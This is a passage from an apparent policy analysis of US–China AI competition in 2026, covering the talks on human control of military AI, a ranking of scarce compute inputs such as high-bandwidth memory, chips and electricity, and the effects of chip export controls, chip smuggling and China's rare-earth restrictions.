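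Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, explained the plan in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Regular exchanges would teach each government something about how the other judges its models. The more limited incident channel could prevent one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not require either government to reveal how capable its models are. A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out.

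Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, China's foreign ministry said the countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, but did not mention limits on military systems. Xi and President Biden had made a narrower agreement in November 2024 that humans must decide on the use of nuclear weapons.

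Bessent did not explain what counts as human involvement, which could mean that an officer approves each strike or only the operation as a whole. By Vaynman and Volpe's criteria, such a promise is among the hardest kinds to verify, because a system whose operator considers every target looks the same from outside as one whose operator approves every target without considering it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

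None of these commitments is a treaty, and neither government has announced a penalty for breaking them. As of late November, no one had publicly confirmed that the incident channel was working or that the dialogue had held its promised session. The competition has continued. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. In the same interview, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of the technology.

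The two presidents' next chance to go further is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, which Trump says Xi will attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

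## Which inputs are scarcest and slowest to build

Amodei considers chips the hardest input to get, supporters of industry say it is factories and power, and middle powers hope it is something they already make. Three tests can help settle the question: how scarce each input is now, how long new capacity takes to build, and how far something else can replace it. The table combines these tests by estimating how long a well-funded buyer with access to American and allied suppliers would wait for a large additional amount of each input, starting in late 2026. The ranking is a judgement, and some inputs rank close together.

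| Rank | Input | Scarcity in late 2026 | Time to add capacity | What could replace it | American and Chinese positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High-bandwidth memory | Severe, perhaps until 2030 | Three years or more for a new plant | Slower memory, for some tasks | One of the three leading makers is American; China makes little |
| 2 | Advanced logic chips and lithography | Demand exceeds supply | Years for a new factory | Older machines, at a higher cost | American firms design the chips and TSMC makes most of them; China lacks the best machines |
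| 3 | Electricity and grid connections | Depends on the location | One to several years | Another site, private generators, more efficient chips | China generates more than twice as much electricity |
| 4 | Data centres | Many American projects are late | One to two years | Renting | Five American companies own most AI compute |
| 5 | Advanced packaging | Short, but easing | About a year | Very little | TSMC does most of it |
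| 6 | Researchers | Scarce at the top | Months to hire, years to train | AI, to a disputed extent | Both countries are far ahead of the rest |
| 7 | Capital | Ample for leading American firms | Months | Supplier credit, state subsidies | Markets pay in the United States; the state can pay in China |
| 8 | Data and algorithms | Low | Months to copy | More compute | The United States has a small lead |

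### Memory and logic chips

One sign that an input is scarce is that AI chips already use most of the supply. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12 percent of advanced logic chips, the processors that do the calculations. To double their output, they could get more logic chips by outbidding phone and laptop makers, but suppliers would have to make more memory and packaging because almost nobody else was buying them.

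Packaging ran short first, in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*. But TSMC can expand it fairly quickly. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* cites industry estimates of 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 and a target of 227,000 in 2027. The techsoda newsletter's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* cites a forecast that the shortfall would shrink from about 20 percent to 10 percent during 2026. Equipment delays could still disrupt the expansion, because some factory tools now take eight months to arrive instead of three to six.

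Memory takes longer. SK Hynix, the largest supplier after Samsung, expects the shortage to last until 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). The company is spending at least $30 billion on new capacity this year, about a third more than in 2025. It has also moved its construction schedule at Yongin in South Korea forward by 12 years, but told investors that even this would not meet demand (Sherri Wang, 2026, *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years*). One of its new plants, a $13 billion project, will not open until 2030 (Root.cz, *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix*).

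Memory makers benefit when buyers fear a shortage, so their contracts are better evidence of a shortage than their forecasts. Customers have reserved all the high-bandwidth memory that Samsung plans to make in 2027, according to Dir.bg's *Samsung предупреди за още по-тежък недостиг на памети през 2027 г*. The Tribune's *Global memory deficit set to prolong Korean chip supercycle through 2028* reports that Micron has sold more than 75 percent of its planned output for fiscal 2027. The evidence for later years is weaker. UDN's *SK海力士：記憶體缺到2030年* reports that SK Hynix has sold out through 2029, but that its long-term contracts cover only a little over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028.

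Memory makers have already used the quickest remedy for the shortage, switching production lines from ordinary to high-bandwidth memory. This spread the shortage to memory for phones, computers and servers. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52 percent of spending on AI chip components in early 2024 to 63 percent in late 2025, while logic chips stayed near 13 percent.

The input with the most concentrated market is not always the scarcest. On the concentration index described earlier, packaging has almost twice the score of high-bandwidth memory, but TSMC can double its packaging capacity in about a year, while a new memory plant takes several years to build.

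Logic chips are a close second to memory. They rank lower because AI companies can still take some logic capacity from other users. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC's two most advanced processes were both short of capacity in September. TSMC plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion this year and to build about 20 plants over the next few years, according to ServerNews' *TSMC направляет «разведчиков» в США*. For an ally that can buy ASML's lithography machines, the wait for them is part of the time it takes to build a factory, but a country that has to develop its own waits much longer for them than for anything else in the table.

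### A different order for China

In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Its output is equivalent to 0.88 million of Nvidia's older H100 chips, while Nvidia's is equivalent to 23 million, so Huawei's total is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. These estimates come from models of the supply chain, but even the values most favourable to Huawei put it at only 6 percent.

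Memory is the main limit. Chinese factories can supply enough high-bandwidth memory for only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips. Another 510,000 use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. The other 750,000 probably use a slower kind that China makes in large quantities. Huawei designed these chips for the first stage of answering a query, when the model processes the prompt, because that stage needs a lot of calculation but not such fast access to memory. The slower memory can therefore replace high-bandwidth memory for only part of the work.

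More memory would not be enough for China to catch up. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much high-bandwidth memory as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei. Epoch AI expects this ratio to fall to 11 by 2028, but by then Nvidia will get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. With only Chinese memory, Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's would be

$$\frac{1}{11\times 9} \approx 1\%.$$

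By 2028, the low performance of each Chinese chip starts to matter more than the supply of memory. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does, and Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. Memory is China's main bottleneck now, and lithography will probably take its place by the end of the decade. Chinese developers can also import chips or rent them abroad, as far as export controls allow.

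### Electricity and data centres

Electricity is the hardest input to rank. In January 2026, the world's AI chips were equivalent to more than 15 million H100s and needed over 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. (This chip count is about ten times that of Abecassis and colleagues, who presumably included only known large clusters.) At the same efficiency, the chips Nvidia makes in 2026 would need about 15 gigawatts more. Newer chips do more computation per watt, but even at twice the efficiency, Nvidia's 2026 chips would need more than 7 gigawatts.

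The United States is struggling to connect large electricity users such as data centres to the grid. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* reports that in June federal regulators ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting these users. ServerNews cites a June report that construction had begun on only half of the American data centres due to open in 2026. TSMC has since sent staff to the United States to check construction progress and whether the sites will have power.

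So far, suppliers of memory and logic chips can sell everything they make, which suggests that chips are the tighter limit overall. But companies order chips well before they need them, and some orders may be for data centres that won't open on time. If enough projects are late, electricity could become the scarcest input in the United States in 2027 even if the supply of memory doesn't grow. Investors are worried about slow construction, which is one reason SK Hynix's shares have lost half their value since the middle of the year.

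Electricity still ranks below memory because buyers have more ways to deal with a shortage. They can choose another region or country, build their own generators, or reduce their use when the grid is under strain. Electricity ranks much lower for China because the country generates more than twice as much as the United States and has far fewer AI chips to run.

A company that can't wait for a new data centre can rent space in an existing one. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the AI compute that Epoch AI tracked at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Anthropic warns in its share-sale prospectus that its main cloud suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also compete with it and could put their own needs first (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

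Some developers have nonetheless expanded very fast by renting hardware. OpenAI owns very little of the hardware it uses, but its computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Five leading American developers together used the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025, or about two-fifths of the world total reported in January.

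### Capital, researchers and ideas

Capital ranks low because lenders and shareholders can provide it within months, though they can also withdraw it quickly. Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the year after September 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, or $68 billion a year, and at that rate the payments would use up all its revenue. It also had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and credit lines, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. Anthropic can make its payments for now, but it needs rapid growth or willing investors to pay the rest.

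The evidence on researchers is thinner. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), citing The Economist, puts the United States and China well ahead of other countries in top AI researchers. Training more takes years, although a rich company can hire them from another employer within months. This only moves the shortage to that employer, but it may be enough for a company trying to get ahead of its competitors.

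Data and algorithms come last because rivals can soon copy them, as Leicht's estimate of a four-month lag for open models suggests. An actor can also use more compute to generate new training data or to make up for less efficient algorithms. Finding better algorithms is harder because researchers need compute to test their ideas in experiments.

### How companies buy ahead

Companies deal with long waits by signing contracts years in advance. SK Hynix has agreements with 14 major customers, usually for five years, and some of Micron's run through 2031. Power contracts can last much longer. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* lists a 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts at a site in Kentucky, with delivery in 2027 and 2028. Suppliers and customers also form financial ties. Amazon has invested $8 billion in Anthropic through convertible notes and offers it a credit facility that becomes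 available as Amazon delivers computing capacity.

Anthropic's deal with Google and Broadcom, which produces Google's AI chips, shows that a buyer may have to wait for new capacity. Anthropic (2026) announced the agreement in April, for several gigawatts starting in 2027. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts the amount at five gigawatts.

Anthropic gives up flexibility to get this kind of security. Its five-year leases of Google's chips from Broadcom will cost about $161.2 billion, and it can't simply cancel them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that it also owes Google at least $121.3 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. In a related $63 billion arrangement, banks and the investment firm Blackstone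 are financing a new company that will buy Broadcom's equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom could owe about $43 billion.

The other deal is with SpaceX, which already had a large stock of Nvidia chips. It mostly changes who uses existing chips, unlike the Google and Broadcom deal, which pays for new capacity. Between May and October 2026, Anthropic signed agreements to rent up to $120.5 billion worth of computing through 2029. It expects full capacity in December, at about $3.1 billion a month. But either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027, so Anthropic could lose the capacity within months of getting it.

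Contracts of this size also force companies to guess future demand. Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it thinks possible. A standard formula for choosing how much stock to buy shows how cautious this is. If each unit of missing capacity costs a company $u$ in lost profit and each unit of unused capacity costs it $o$, it should buy enough to cover demand with probability

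$$q = \frac{u}{u+o}.$$

Taken literally, $q = 0.1$ means that Anthropic treats unused capacity as nine times as costly as missing capacity. That could be sensible for a company that might go bankrupt if it bought too much. But it means that demand should exceed capacity about nine times in ten, so Anthropic's shortage is partly a choice. Anthropic does report that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment". A state project that treated the two costs as equal would buy enough to cover the median forecast of demand. Chip factories limit the total supply of compute, but each buyer's share also depends on how much money it is willing to risk.

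### If AI does the research

The order could change if AI systems took over most AI research. Good researchers would become plentiful, but they would still need compute to test their ideas. The effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which measures how easily research labour can replace compute for experiments. Economists often write research output $R$ as

$$R = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma},$$

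where $L$ is research labour and $K$ is compute for experiments, both measured relative to today. (At $\sigma = 1$, the formula becomes $\sqrt{LK}$.) Suppose AI multiplies research labour by 100:

| Elasticity | Output with the same compute | Output with twice the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (strong substitutes) | 30 times | 33 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 14 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times |
| Close to 0 (strong complements) | No increase | 2 times |

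If labour and compute are strong substitutes, a hundred times as many researchers can achieve a great deal with today's chips, and doubling the number of chips adds little. If they are strong complements, the new researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments, and output can grow only as fast as compute.

Nobody knows which row is right. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from how AI developers responded to changes in the relative prices of researchers and compute. In their first model, the two appear to be strong substitutes. Their second model, which allows for the possibility that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models, gives an elasticity close to 0. The same data support opposite conclusions, depending on whether small experiments reliably predict what will work in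 a large model. Both estimates also rely on rough measures of wages and research compute.

Other work doesn't settle the matter. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumed an elasticity of 1 for R&D in general. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI can replace human researchers but leaves out compute for experiments, which it notes could be a bottleneck. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the existing estimates inconclusive and proposes better tests. Ideally, a laboratory would randomly assign its teams different amounts of labour and experimental compute and compare their progress. It could save money by varying AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

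Developers could free up more compute for experiments by serving fewer customers. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute went to research and training in 2025, so OpenAI could roughly double its compute for that work. Anthropic used at least 66 percent of its compute for research, training and internal work in the first half of 2026, so it could increase that amount by at most about half. Either company could do this only once, and would lose the revenue that pays for its next chips. AI systems doing research also run on the same chips as the experiments, so a developer would have to divide its compute between them.

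After that, compute could grow only as fast as factories and power supplies. Memory and logic chips would still be the scarcest inputs, with electricity close behind, and researchers would become the least scarce. AI might design better factories or direct their construction, as proponents of an industrial explosion expect, but the first ones would still take time to build. So if labour and compute are complements, rivals have longer to respond, and the country that builds fastest gains the most. If they are substitutes, an actor with enough chips could advance a long way before anyone finished a new factory.

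### Where to start

An actor that starts now and can wait until the early 2030s should first sign contracts for memory and logic chips, or help pay for new chip plants, and apply for grid connections at the same time. It can wait to build data centres until the power is certain. It should buy finished chips last, because each new generation does more computation with the same electricity. It can also hire researchers late, unless it needs them to choose what to build.

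A memory plant or chip factory started today would probably open too late for an actor that expects transformative AI by late 2028, so that actor has to get a larger share of what suppliers already plan to make. It can rent existing chips, as Anthropic does from SpaceX, or try to buy the memory for 2028 that no long-term contract yet covers. It can also finish a data centre in time if it has a site with electricity, which Leicht wants middle powers to offer.

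China has fewer options over two years. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as Chinese factories could supply in 2028. New Chinese plants could matter a great deal in the 2030s, but until then China would have to rely mainly on foreign chips, more efficient algorithms and wider use of the models it already has.

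## What happened when states cut each other off

China is short of memory and modern lithography machines partly because the United States and its allies refuse to sell them. China, which refines most of the world's rare earths, has in turn restricted their export. These controls are the main real-world test of whether a country can deny a rival an input, since both sides have had time to look for ways around them.

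### American controls on chips

In October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require licences for selling China advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. BIS wanted to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage". In 2023, Japan and the Netherlands, home to other leading makers of chipmaking equipment, introduced export licences for many of their own machines, and BIS tightened its rules that October. In December 2024, BIS's next large step, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), added restrictions on high-bandwidth memory. By then, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, the aims included delaying China's AI and holding back its chip industry.

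The US government was less consistent about other countries and about weaker chips. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes it as a worldwide tiered licensing system with new controls on some model weights. American companies and allied governments protested, and in May the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

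The US government changed its policy twice within months on the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the earlier controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) reports that Chinese companies had bought almost $18 billion worth when BIS imposed a licence requirement in April 2025. The US government lifted the restriction in July, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this was part of a deal on rare-earth magnets. The Chinese government then restricted H20 imports. In December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the much stronger H200 in return for a share of the revenue. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has nonetheless collapsed.

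### Renting chips abroad

The early controls covered the sale of chips but left it unclear whether Chinese companies could rent them. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had advised that providing computing capacity as a service was not an export. Demand therefore moved to China's neighbours. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American AI chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

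By November 2026, rented chips supplied about a fifth of China's compute, according to a model in ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. Their share of the compute China could use to train the most advanced models was higher, at a third, because rented chips are in larger clusters than most in China. That third was equivalent to about 1.2 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. ChinaTalk calls these figures illustrative.

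In mid-November, the Commerce Department closed much of this route. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the new rule, and WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement within the government. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies with a Chinese parent access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of compute used in export law. ChinaTalk puts this fairly low threshold at roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that already serve such companies above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence. Most shipments of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States.

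BIS claims that its 2023 rules already prohibited these rentals. The same measure formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, so a narrower set of licences replaces the worldwide system.

How much the rule slows China depends mainly on enforcement. In ChinaTalk's model, for every 10 percentage points of China's rented compute that the rule blocks, the growth of China's frontier compute is delayed by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. Blocking 30 percent would delay it by a little over three months, and a six-month delay, the figure in the article's title, would require blocking more than half. The delay in AI capability is probably shorter, since Chinese developers can also learn from American models or steal them.

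Several gaps could reduce the rule's effect. It exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose which videos to show. The company DayOne runs the two largest sites in Johor, the Malaysian state with most of the known data centres for Chinese tenants. It earns 69 percent of its revenue from a short-video company that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance. If BIS reads the exemption broadly, much of this capacity could remain available. ChinaTalk also notes that the rule does not yet cover data centres inside the United States.

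The rule makes it harder for chip factories to ship advanced chips for designers that BIS has not approved, which closes a route Chinese designers had used. But it also affects friendly countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that designers based in Israel cannot qualify for one of the two exempt categories, so those without an existing approval face immediate disruption.

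### Smuggling

Chinese buyers can also get controlled chips from smugglers, and selling such chips is legal inside China. Epoch AI added up the chips in indictments and press investigations and got the equivalent of about 282,000 H100s by the end of 2025. Some of these may never have reached China, and investigators will have missed other shipments. A rough version of the calculation is

$$\text{smuggled chips} = \frac{A\,r}{d},$$

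where $A$ is the number of chips in known cases, $r$ the share of them that reached China and $d$ the share of all smuggling that investigators found. If half of the known chips arrived and investigators found a quarter of the total, smugglers brought in 564,000. If investigators found only a tenth, the total is 1.4 million, and if they found four-fifths, it is 176,000.

Epoch AI combined a more detailed version of this method with an estimate based on the number of Chinese dealers and their sales. Its median estimate is that 660,000 H100 equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of all the compute in China at that time. It is three-quarters of what Huawei will make in 2026, but less than 3 percent of what Nvidia will.

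Chip smuggling into China tripled between 2024 and 2025 by Epoch AI's median estimates, partly because the temporary H20 ban made it more profitable. Chinese buyers may pay one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Large numbers of chips have evaded the controls, but the controls still have some effect, since few buyers would pay that premium if they could easily get enough chips legally.

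### What the chip controls caused

The controls affect how much compute China has and how much it can make itself, and the two effects may point in opposite directions.

Export controls have almost certainly reduced the amount of compute China has. Without them, Nvidia would probably still have better chips than Huawei, but Chinese companies could have bought them. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for data centres in Southeast Asia, which would have nearly doubled China's rented compute for frontier work, but the US Bureau of Industry and Security returned the applications without a decision. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculated that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more AI compute than it could produce itself until at least 2028. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so three million would have more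 than three times the processing power of Huawei's 2026 output.

That comparison overstates the effect if Beijing would have refused the chips. Beijing restricted H20 imports when Washington was ready to allow them, so some of Nvidia's losses in China are due to Chinese policy.

The effect on what China can make is harder to judge because different controls work against each other. A ban on selling chips gives Huawei customers who would have preferred Nvidia. Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, with orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Bans on chipmaking equipment and memory limit how many of these orders Huawei can fill, and Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese factories can barely keep up.

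Extra customers also improve Huawei's software, which is years behind Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips but could not complete the run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI expects that as more Chinese developers have to use Huawei's chips, they will find such faults and help fix them.

Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* concludes that the American blockade spurred China's chip industry. But the same article notes that Huawei launched its Ascend line of AI chips in 2018, four years before the October 2022 export controls, and CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) says self-sufficiency in advanced chips had been a top government priority for many years. China would therefore have built an AI chip industry anyway. The controls probably changed how fast it grew, and they gave it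 large commercial customers that the government might otherwise have struggled to persuade to buy Chinese chips.

The memory controls show how long a cut-off can take to work. Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the controls took effect in December 2024, enough for one to two million Huawei chips. Epoch AI expects this stock to run out in 2026, so the shortage is only now reaching its full effect. The equipment controls have been less successful at limiting the number of Chinese-made processors than their quality. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated that SMIC's capacity for advanced chips would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027.

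Huawei's strongest chip in 2026 has about half the arithmetic performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's B300 is rated at about seven times the speed of Huawei's chip, and Epoch AI expects the gap to reach 17.5 times in 2027. Huawei partly makes up for this by connecting many more chips into one system. The gap also looks smaller per dollar. Assuming prices of $20,000 for Huawei's chip and $40,000 for Nvidia's, Nvidia's provides 3.4 times as much computation per dollar, but both can move the same amount of data to and from memory per dollar. Moving data quickly matters for running models, and Tom's Hardware also thinks Chinese chips are becoming competitive for that use. Most developers still want Nvidia's chips for training.

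Supporters and critics of the controls can both cite Epoch AI's most optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, in which Huawei's output rises to between 12 and 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030. That would still be less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028, so a supporter of Amodei's strategy would call the controls a success. But Huawei would be making about as much compute in one year as the whole world had at the start of 2026. If Ding is right that wide use matters more than having the best model, that much compute could be enough for most of what China wants to do.

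The controls have therefore been fairly effective at limiting China's compute in the years that Amodei considers decisive, but they are much less likely to stop China from eventually supplying its own factories and offices.

### China's controls on minerals

According to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks*, China mines about 60 percent of the rare earths used in magnets, refines more than 90 percent of them and makes almost 95 percent of permanent magnets. China is also the largest refiner of 19 out of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70 percent (IEA text reprinted by Electric Energy Online, 2026).

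China has used this position to restrict exports in several steps. In August 2023, it began to require export licences for gallium and germanium, which are used in some semiconductors. In December 2024, the same month as the American memory controls, it banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard industrial materials to the United States. In April 2025, after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, it required export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which are needed for the strong magnets in electric cars and missiles.

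In October 2025, China announced much broader controls. They covered five more rare earths and would also have applied to products foreign companies make with Chinese rare earths, just as the United States controls foreign chips made with American technology. After Trump and Xi met late that month, China suspended these measures for a year and also suspended its ban on mineral exports to the United States.

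China has extended both suspensions only into January 2027. On 9 November 2026, a day before the first was due to end, China extended it to 10 January, The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* reports. Later that month it extended the other to 27 January, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). During the suspensions, China still requires export licences, including for the seven rare earths it restricted in April 2025, and still bans sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the American military.

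### What the mineral controls achieved

The April 2025 licensing requirement had an immediate effect on China's exports of rare-earth magnets. In May they were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, according to Chinese customs figures, and they recovered over the summer as officials issued more licences. The IEA, quoted in Khaleej Times' *Investment in critical minerals falls in 2025*, found that some carmakers had to cut production or stop it temporarily. The cause is fairly clear in this case because the factories had customers and lacked only the parts.

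The IEA found in 2026 that gallium, dysprosium and terbium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China, and germanium almost three times as much. The controls probably account for most of this difference, because rising demand alone would tend to raise prices in China too. The gap existed while the harshest measures were suspended, which suggests that ordinary licensing is enough to keep foreign buyers short of these minerals.

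China got concessions for relaxing its controls. Lutnick's remark suggests that China obtained H20 sales in July 2025, though it then chose to make little use of them. In the November 2025 deal, Washington agreed not to impose an additional 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods, according to Exame's *China dá mais dois meses de trégua aos EUA* (2026). In exchange, China promised general licences for exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users.

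The threat of full controls may have been even more useful than the licences. According to Enlit World, the IEA estimates that the October 2025 measures could endanger $6.5 trillion of yearly production outside China. This is the value of all production that depends on the minerals, so the actual loss would be smaller if factories had stocks or could do without some of the minerals.

China's minerals have helped protect it from some tariffs, but they have not led Washington to give up the controls on its best chips. The United States issued its rule on rented chips a week after China extended the rare-earth pause. China extended the second pause about a week later, and the United States then announced a planned 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods. Beijing may also be saving its strongest measures for the talks about what happens after 10 January.

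### How use weakens a chokepoint

A cut-off teaches buyers that their supplier is unreliable. Suppose a buyer would lose $L$ in a cut-off, believes one will happen in any given year with probability $p$, and could avoid the danger by paying $c$ more each year for a safer supply. It should pay if

$$pL > c, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{c}{L}.$$

If a cut-off would cost a buyer 100 and safer supply costs an extra 5 a year, the buyer should switch once it thinks the yearly chance of a cut-off is above 5 percent. A carmaker that had never had trouble buying magnets might have guessed 1 percent. After its factory stopped in 2025, it might guess 20 percent, and a suspension of the restrictions would not bring its estimate back down to 1 percent. Companies in countries that neither side has targeted can draw the same conclusion.

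The record suggests that a country can use a chokepoint more than once, but only until its customers have a replacement. China restricted rare earth exports in April 2025 and threatened to go much further six months later. It could bargain both times because nobody can replace a refining industry in six months. Each use still makes the leverage end sooner, because it gives more buyers a reason to pay for a replacement.

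Chinese chip buyers have behaved roughly as the theory predicts. They order much more from Huawei than before, and Beijing refused to return to depending on Nvidia when Washington offered it the H20 again. This has left Chinese developers with much less compute than they could use.

Buyers of rare earths have moved more slowly. Governments more than quadrupled their commitments to finance critical minerals between 2023 and 2025, but total investment in the sector fell by 9 percent in 2025. Private investors have good reason to hesitate. If terbium costs five times as much in Europe as in China, the European price could fall by up to 80 percent once China stopped restricting exports, and a new refinery that relied on the high price might go bankrupt. By suspending its controls for two months at a time, China can still threaten to restore them while making such an investment look risky. Governments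 can remove this obstacle by guaranteeing a minimum price or paying part of the cost, which lowers $c$.

The IEA reports that the United States and Malaysia are reducing China's share of rare-earth refining, the main exception to a trend towards greater concentration in 2025. But *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026), from the Bank of Finland's research institute BOFIT, describes the new capacity outside China as relatively small.

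| Input | Who has to replace it | Substitute by late 2026 | Outlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI chips, controlled since October 2022 | China | Huawei makes less than 4 percent of Nvidia's compute | At best 12 to 18 percent of Nvidia's 2028 output by 2030 |
| High-bandwidth memory, controlled since December 2024 | China | Enough for about 240,000 Huawei chips a year | Twenty times the production capacity of late 2025 by the end of 2028 |
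| The most advanced lithography machines | China | Older machines that print each layer in several steps | Chinese machines after 2030 |
| Rare earths, some under licence since April 2025 | The United States and its allies | Small refineries, including in the United States and Malaysia | China still refines more than 90 percent |

So far, neither side has replaced what the other withholds. China has had longer to try and has concentrated its money and customers on a few companies, but lithography is the harder technical problem. Two decades ago, other countries still made about half of the world's permanent magnets. They could probably rebuild that industry faster than China can develop its own lithography, if their governments keep funding the work after the next truce.

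## Whether a lead becomes lasting dominance

American laboratories have much more compute than Chinese ones, and the chip controls should preserve that advantage for some years. To achieve lasting dominance, the United States would also have to stay ahead in AI models, turn better models into military or economic superiority, and keep that superiority while rivals copied its technology and strengthened their defences. China would have to do the same if it took the lead.

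### How large the lead is

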